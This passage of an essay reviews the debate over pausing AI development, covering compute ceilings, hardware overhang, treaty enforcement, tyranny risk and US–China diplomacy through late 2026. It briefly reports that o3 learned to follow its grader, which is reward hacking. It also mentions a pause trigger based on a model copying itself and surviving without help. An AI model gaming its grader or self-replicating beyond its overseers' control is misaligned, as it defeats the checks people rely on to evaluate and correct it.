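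Stein-Perlman agreed with Belrose that a pause at a low level of compute would be a mistake, but concluded that governments should set a high ceiling on training compute. In his example, powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2030 with a training run of $10^{30}$ FLOP. He thought many of her objections applied to a ceiling of $10^{23}$ but not to one of $10^{28}$. Under the higher ceiling, better algorithms and more computing power for running models would eventually produce powerful AI anyway. Governments would never have to lift the ceiling, so there would be no sudden jump in capabilities from lifting it.

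Since nobody knows the right level in advance, he suggested a ceiling that started near $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2023 and doubled every year. It would reach his $10^{30}$ when

$$10^{26}\times 2^t = 10^{30}, \qquad t = \frac{4}{\log_{10} 2} \approx 13.3 \text{ years},$$

or around the start of 2037. At fivefold growth from GPT-4, labs without a ceiling would get there around the end of 2029, which is close to his guess.

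The real delay would be much shorter than seven years, because algorithms would keep improving. If they became three times as efficient every year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year under the ceiling instead of fifteenfold. Labs would match the effective compute of a $10^{30}$ FLOP run using early 2030 algorithms after $t$ years, where $6^t = 10^4 \times 3^{6.3}$. This gives about nine years, or late 2032, so the delay would be a little under three years. That is less than a campaigner for a total stop would want, but progress would be slower throughout, and there would be no jump at the end unless someone abolished the ceiling.

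Belrose considered a gradual end to a pause but thought it could not fully solve the problem, because the compute that labs could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. That would happen only if the law let labs catch up to the old trend. After a two-year pause, a government could let the legal limit rise fivefold a year, which would keep labs permanently two years behind. The government would then have to resist pressure to raise the limit faster from companies that already owned the chips, and Belrose doubted that governments would manage such a careful policy.

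The anonymous researcher from a major AI lab preferred a "conditional pause", which would begin only when standard tests found dangerous capabilities. One possible trigger was a model that could do, with 80 per cent reliability, 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without help. The lab could continue only after producing enough evidence that the danger would not arise. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study than under a ban set at GPT-4's level. They might also find it easier to win support for a halt once there was a visible reason for one.

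The researcher accepted that overhang was one of the main objections, but thought it was less serious for a later pause, partly because progress would have slowed by then. So far, progress has sped up. If a conditional pause stops labs from making models more capable by any means, unused improvements in algorithms will build up as well as chips. A compute ceiling mostly avoids this additional buildup. At the rates in the table, a two-year conditional pause would build up a factor of 25 in compute and 9 in efficiency, or 225 together. The later start may justify this, but a conditional pause would need to end even more gradually.

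### Overhangs in other technologies

If Belrose was right about overhang, one might expect similar jumps when other technologies stopped and restarted. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from December 2023, describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress followed a steady trend, paused because of something external, and then grew rapidly back to the trend because inputs had improved, such as engines for cars. The search found no good example.

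The closest example of such a jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but their progress paused for a technical reason, since the next generation needed three changes to work together. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than they had before it began, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

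AI Impacts suggested several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom remove restrictions completely. In 1974 biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not come back quickly. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs will improve more slowly. Belrose had argued that chip development would be hard to stop because so many other industries use chips. That argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, when spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year.

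A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not labs are training frontier models. Recent evidence supports the view that compute is a limit. Epoch AI reported that the price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for them.

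The search is also weaker evidence than "several hundred graphs" suggests. Most of those technologies never had a pause with an outside cause, so they could not have shown an overhang. The land speed record is the one clear case of faster growth after such a pause, and the better engines did produce a jump there. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, readers considered the growth of the US navy between the world wars, but naval tonnage depends mostly on how threatened a country feels. The study gives some reason to doubt that overhang is the default, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen to a technology limited by one input while factories kept producing more of that input.

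Stein-Perlman had described the disagreement more precisely in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* as whether labs would catch up after a pause to where they would have been, or resume at the old rate and stay behind. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but did not know where. One way to find out would be to estimate how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, progress depends on compute and labs could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, labs also need the experience of building each model in turn, which a pause would delay.

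### Is progress still gradual?

Belrose compared a pause with a world where AI improves slowly enough for people to correct its faults. Some recent results make that world look less likely. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

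A single test can make steady progress look sudden, as Belrose pointed out in 2023 about earlier "emergent" abilities. If a model's ability rises at a constant rate and its score follows the usual S-shaped curve, the score could go from 1 to 13 per cent in one period and from 13 to 70 per cent in the next period of the same length. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines many tests. The best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. These models work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI put the rate for models without this kind of reasoning at 6 points a year.

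So progress has been continuous, as Belrose expected, but more than twice as fast as before. The speedup came without a pause, alongside a new way of training and using models. Steady progress is also not very reassuring if people correct faults more slowly than models improve. For example, OpenAI already had stronger models by the time researchers showed that o3 had learned to follow its grader. Belrose's reasons for fearing a fast takeoff are therefore also reasons to worry about development without a pause. A pause that ends badly could still be worse, but it is no longer clear that takeoff without one would be as slow as she had in mind.

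### Pauses that include hardware

Belrose's prediction of a hardware overhang depended on governments leaving chip development alone. She noted that neither the open letter nor the main proposal of the campaign group PauseAI would have stopped chip development, though PauseAI accepted that hardware restrictions might be necessary eventually. But in October 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in *We're Not Ready* a pause that would also cover building more chips for large training runs and research on algorithms to make those runs more powerful. The pause would end with a small increase in scale, followed by another pause if the next step looked dangerous. He thought this could continue for decades.

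Hardware had become a main target by 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders announced plans for a bill to stop construction of new data centres in the United States. Some campaigners went further and proposed halting the production and sale of new AI chips for data centres. Governments would enforce the halt through the few companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. The campaigners accepted that this could cost trillions of dollars, since scientists, hospitals and weather forecasters use the same chips.

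These proposals would remove much of the overhang that Belrose predicted. A ban on new data centres would limit the number of chips, though companies could still put better ones into existing buildings. A ban on new chips would also prevent those upgrades. Neither ban would stop research on algorithms, although researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Labs could still use each improvement as they found it. When a ban ended, companies could not immediately recover the growth they had missed. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

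Existing chips would remain a problem if the same law also limited the size of training runs. Labs could have a large unused capacity when the limit ended, even if nobody had made a new chip in the meantime. To avoid a jump, a government would have to raise that limit in steps as well.

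## Whether countries would join a pause, and what enforcing it would risk

Belrose's third claim was that a pause would move AI development elsewhere instead of stopping it. A treaty could prevent this, but she thought one was unlikely because each country could gain enormous wealth and military strength by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating. She also thought advocates would struggle to persuade every government that alignment is as hard as pessimists think. She therefore asked what would happen if some Western countries paused and the rest of the world continued a little more slowly.

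### Where the work would go

Belrose expected illegal labs to appear in the pausing countries, rent computing power abroad, and care less about safety than legal labs. The least cautious researchers would join foreign labs, often remotely, and other governments would invest more in AI to get ahead while they could. She also expected legal labs to find loopholes, such as training models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. As rivals caught up, political pressure would build to end the pause quickly, and a sudden end would release the hardware overhang. If support for the pause held, governments might be tempted to attack countries that kept developing AI. She quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", though he was describing how to enforce an international agreement.

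Some of these predictions conflict because they assume different levels of political support for a pause. A government that tolerates loopholes and gives up once rivals catch up is unlikely to bomb foreign data centres. A pause could collapse if support is weak or lead to war if support is strong, but counting both dangers in full would overstate the risk. Belrose admitted that parts of her account were probably wrong. The most robust part is that pausing countries would lose ground to rivals, because this would happen whether support was weak or strong.

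Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote for himself, gave a way to estimate how quickly rivals would catch up in a March 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He used an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leader stands still, a rival with a fraction $f$ of its compute draws level after

$$t = 8\log_2(1/f)\ \text{months}.$$

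A rival with a tenth of the compute needs a little over two years to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs about four and a half. Carlsmith expected algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause if fewer people worked on them. But the best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones. American labs have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer. Even so, a "surgical pause" that used up the lead would now be much shorter than the two years in Alexander's example.

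Attempts to hold rivals back have had mixed results. Within a year of Washington tightening controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. The Australian Institute of International Affairs concludes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that capability "migrated rather than disappeared". But phone chips are weak evidence about the much larger systems that train frontier models, and the controls may have slowed China without stopping it.

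### The straw man charge

Manheim replied in the thread that Belrose had built a "giant straw man". He said she had attacked a temporary pause by some countries, whereas he wanted a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose answered that a stop-gap is temporary by definition, and that calling a pause a stop-gap does not mean a global pause will follow. The remaining question is whether a stop-gap that didn't lead to a global pause would leave the world worse off than no pause.

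Manheim said none of the immediate steps he proposed, such as monitoring compute, was a pause. Belrose thought this preparation made no difference, because advocates would still end up either pausing with too few countries or backing down.

Manheim was right that he had not proposed the policy Belrose attacked. But his plan also asked each country to ban models larger than GPT-4, and if only a few did so, the result would be a unilateral pause. Another commenter advised campaigners to ask for an international agreement and to be wary of intermediate goals, some of which might make success only slightly more likely but failure much worse.

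Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026) is a comic dialogue about this dispute. A supporter keeps proposing a pause that America and China would negotiate and verify together, and an opponent keeps replying that China will win if America pauses alone. The supporter says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and quotes three advocates. PauseAI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. Yudkowsky writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by America and China, then the rest of the world.

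Yet Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a purely domestic measure in Congress, a data-centre bill that Leicht describes in *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht argues that supporters of such measures misjudge the politics even if they are right about the risks. The bill is an example of what Belrose feared, because a national legislature can pass a domestic halt without waiting for a treaty, but it does not make Alexander's quotations misleading.

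Krueger's conditional pause avoids much of this problem. If each country's promise takes effect only when the others' do, no country ends up pausing alone if the campaign fails, though it is unclear whether enough countries would promise. Krueger also says he focuses on America partly because China has shown more interest in slowing down and regulating AI, which weakens Belrose's assumption that rivals would be less careful.

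### Precedents for a ban

Manheim pointed to nuclear weapons, which treaties had "mostly" contained. A commenter replied that the powerful countries had built their arsenals first and then made it expensive for weaker ones to follow. In his view, they limited their own weapons only when they grew tired of paying for them. A pause would require the leaders in AI to stop before they had what they wanted. Manheim answered that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons had also seemed implausible when governments proposed it.

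The commenter then offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful technology with short-term commercial or military value that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim offered two examples, CFCs and human cloning. Governments banned CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, even though industry had to replace them with something more expensive. A United Nations declaration opposes human cloning despite its scientific and medical promise. Manheim conceded that neither was exactly what the commenter had in mind. CFCs had substitutes, and countries did not expect cloning to help them win a war.

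The closest thing to a substitute for frontier AI may be "tool AI", meaning systems that are not general, autonomous and highly capable all at once. Carlsmith discusses this proposal but suspects that giving up the more dangerous systems would mean losing more than its supporters hope. Belrose had similarly argued that governments could ban chemical weapons partly because they are far less useful than advanced AI would be.

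The physical comparison with nuclear weapons is less one-sided. Brookings notes in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that uranium and centrifuges are hard to obtain and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have many permitted uses. That is true of ordinary computers, but the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and frontier training uses large data centres that consume a lot of power. The commenter who thought a ban impossible suggested, as an alternative to a pause, registering big clusters of chips and checking in real time which models they were running. Inspectors would need much the same information to enforce a pause.

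Treaties between rivals have included such checks before. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a proposal on the website of the research group FAR.AI, takes the START treaties as its model. Under those treaties, America and Russia each verified that the other was dismantling nuclear weapons. Under the proposal, America and China could each verify that the other was decommissioning data centres.

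Manheim also distinguished treaties that fail from treaties that backfire. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war, did not prevent war, but he could not think of many treaties that had backfired. One worrying case is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. An AI treaty without inspections could likewise leave countries that complied behind those that cheated.

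The EA Forum published Manheim's separate essay on the subject, *How could a moratorium fail?*, on 22 September. Elsewhere in the debate, a supporter of a moratorium argued that export controls and monitoring could hold back countries that might refuse to join, such as Iran, Russia and North Korea, because they do not make advanced chips and were not close to the frontier. The supporter added that these countries would have less reason to build advanced AI if their rivals had stopped, but accepted that a moratorium would not prevent the spread of AI permanently.

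### The risk of tyranny

Belrose's other objection, the risk of permanent tyranny, applies even if every country joins. She referred readers to two other essays in the debate that make the argument.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* concludes, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could maintain a pause for more than a few decades. Training is getting cheaper, and Barnett thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about $10^{24}$ FLOP, which cost roughly a million dollars in 2023. If a ban raised hardware prices by 1,000 per cent, about a decade of normal progress would cancel the increase. Governments would also have to police what people normally regard as free speech, because better algorithms come from small experiments and published ideas. A country that broke the ban could become richer than the rest of the world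 combined. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though countries gain much less there by refusing to cooperate.

A longer pause would be harder to enforce because training runs keep getting cheaper. At the current rates of improvement in chips and algorithms, the cost of a given run falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year, so a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about 560,000 dollars after five years. A pause would slow both trends, but even if it halved their speed, the cost would fall that far in ten years. Inspectors who began by watching a small number of data centres would then have to watch a great many people, because so many more could afford the run.

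Barnett's essay only partly supports Belrose. He took the prospect of a long pause more seriously than she did, giving a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for at least ten extra years with no fixed end date. One example he cited was Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a complete phase-out. He was "quite uncertain" whether a brief AI pause would be good or bad.

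Quintin Pope's *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* gives her even less support. Pope argued that AI tends to concentrate power anyway, because rich organisations can buy intelligence that obeys them. He thought GPT-4 was already good enough to search citizens' messages for forbidden opinions. He expected a pause on all the leading labs to reduce concentration by letting others catch up, but thought a pause on only half of them would probably increase it. His main worry about regulation was a panel with broad powers to approve uses of AI. He thought politicians would want to control the panel, and that the panel would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment.

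Manheim called world dictatorship a "scary false alternative". He argued that countries had contained nuclear weapons without a world government, and that an AI treaty could likewise rely on inspections by several parties. When he asked which kind of enforcement Belrose had in mind, she said she allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought global governance would very likely be necessary.

Their answers apply to pauses of different lengths. Inspections may be enough while dangerous training requires enormous data centres, but they would miss more of it as training got cheaper. Carlsmith guesses that by controlling compute, a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years. He is much more doubtful that this would work for decades, partly because the surveillance needed to find secret research on algorithms would be frightening in itself.

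He also identifies a problem that would arise well before then. A national AI regulator could approve models without building any, much as an aviation regulator approves aircraft. But an international body would have to examine the secrets of the leading country's AI before approving the next model, and some of the body's staff might pass them to rivals. The leading country might refuse to take part, or insist on controlling development itself, which would concentrate power.

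Belrose put rough numbers on the trade-off. If efforts to establish a global pause worked, she thought the chance of tyranny would be 30 to 40 per cent. She put the existential risk from alignment failure at only 1 to 2 per cent. Suppose a pause removes $a$ percentage points of alignment risk and adds $b$ points of tyranny risk, and that tyranny is $k$ times as bad as an alignment catastrophe. Leaving other effects aside, the pause is worthwhile if

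$$a > kb, \qquad\text{or}\qquad k < \frac{a}{b}.$$

| Alignment risk removed | Tyranny risk added | The pause helps if tyranny is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 35 points | less than about 1/23 as bad |
| 1.5 points | 5 points | less than 3/10 as bad |
| 20 points | 35 points | less than 4/7 as bad |
| 40 points | 35 points | less than 8/7 as bad |

The first row uses the midpoints of her estimates and assumes that the pause removes all alignment risk. Even then, the pause does more harm than good unless tyranny is less than about 1/23 as bad as an alignment catastrophe. The third row starts with a 40 per cent alignment risk and assumes that the pause removes half of it. The last row starts with the same risk but assumes that the pause removes all of it, which makes the pause worthwhile even if tyranny is as bad as an alignment catastrophe.

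Her tyranny estimate is also a total, but only the increase caused by a pause should count against pausing. If Pope is right that AI concentrates power by default, there is some risk of tyranny even without a pause, so the increase is smaller than 35 points. The second row shows that this correction alone may not be enough to justify a pause to someone who accepts her figure for alignment. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous misaligned AI is.

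*Deconfusing pauses long term moratorium vs slowing AI* suggests that regulation and economic measures can slow AI without international consensus, whereas a long moratorium would require unprecedented cooperation. Belrose also preferred slowing to a moratorium. A country that slows down alone still loses ground, though, so slowing reduces the risk of tyranny more than the risk of displacement.

### Would rivals choose to stop?

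People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks it may be closer to a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, a country faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back.

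To see when cooperation pays, let a country value extinction at 0, a world shaped by itself at 1 and a world shaped by its rival at $r$. If both hold back, suppose the resulting world is worth the average, $(1+r)/2$. When the rival holds back, the country prefers to do the same if

$$0.9\,\frac{1+r}{2} > 0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r > \frac19.$$

It would therefore race only if it thought a world shaped by its rival was almost as bad as extinction. But if the rival races, holding back is worth at most 0.4 and winning the race is worth 0.5, so both sides race if each expects the other to.

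A government's beliefs about alignment change the result. If it thinks racing alone carries only a 2 per cent risk, and holding back carries none, it will cooperate only if $r$ is above 0.96. Belrose doubts that every government would accept the pessimists' estimates, which is therefore a serious objection to a treaty. Carlsmith accepts that a country with different beliefs might race whatever others do.

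Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a treaty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers that no country would if it understood that superintelligence would kill everyone. It adds that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them. But the book argues that building superintelligence is itself the fatal step, so North Korea's decision to build the weapons is better evidence of the danger than its decision not to use them.

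The website also has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which admits that its writers are not policymakers or experts in international law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a full example agreement that countries would adopt in stages. It accepts that the agreement would have downsides but argues that a race would be more dangerous.

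Critics have suggested that the treaty plan could backfire because labs that see a ban coming might rush to finish dangerous systems first, as they would if a competitor were about to win. A defender of the plan accepted that labs might act recklessly sooner, but thought they would do so near the end of an ordinary race anyway, and that it would be better for this to happen early, when their systems are weaker. This reply works only if the early rush does not itself produce a dangerous system, which becomes harder to assume as AI improves.

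If some countries refuse to join, companies elsewhere may press their own governments to refuse too, for fear of losing to foreign competitors. In response, supporters would start with transparency and ways to verify compliance, add limits gradually, and try to stop dangerous AI from spreading to countries outside the agreement. This is less risky than asking a few countries to stop immediately, but the limits would still hold only if both America and China joined.

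### Diplomacy in late 2026

The US and China would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted in November that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

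That is more contact than Belrose's essay might suggest, but far from a treaty with inspections. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht thinks the United States is unlikely to accept more than bilateral deals, and that a Chinese-led effort would probably fail without equally strong American support. Bilateral talks could still help, since an agreement between the two leading countries would remove much of the pressure to race.

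The most important countries have so far stayed out of broader agreements. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that America, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no common limits on risk.

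Companies have also become less willing to stop alone. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and cited that decision. Belrose and Manheim had doubted that a halt by one actor would do much good. But Krueger's plan starts with company leaders agreeing to stop if others do, and Anthropic could still agree to that.
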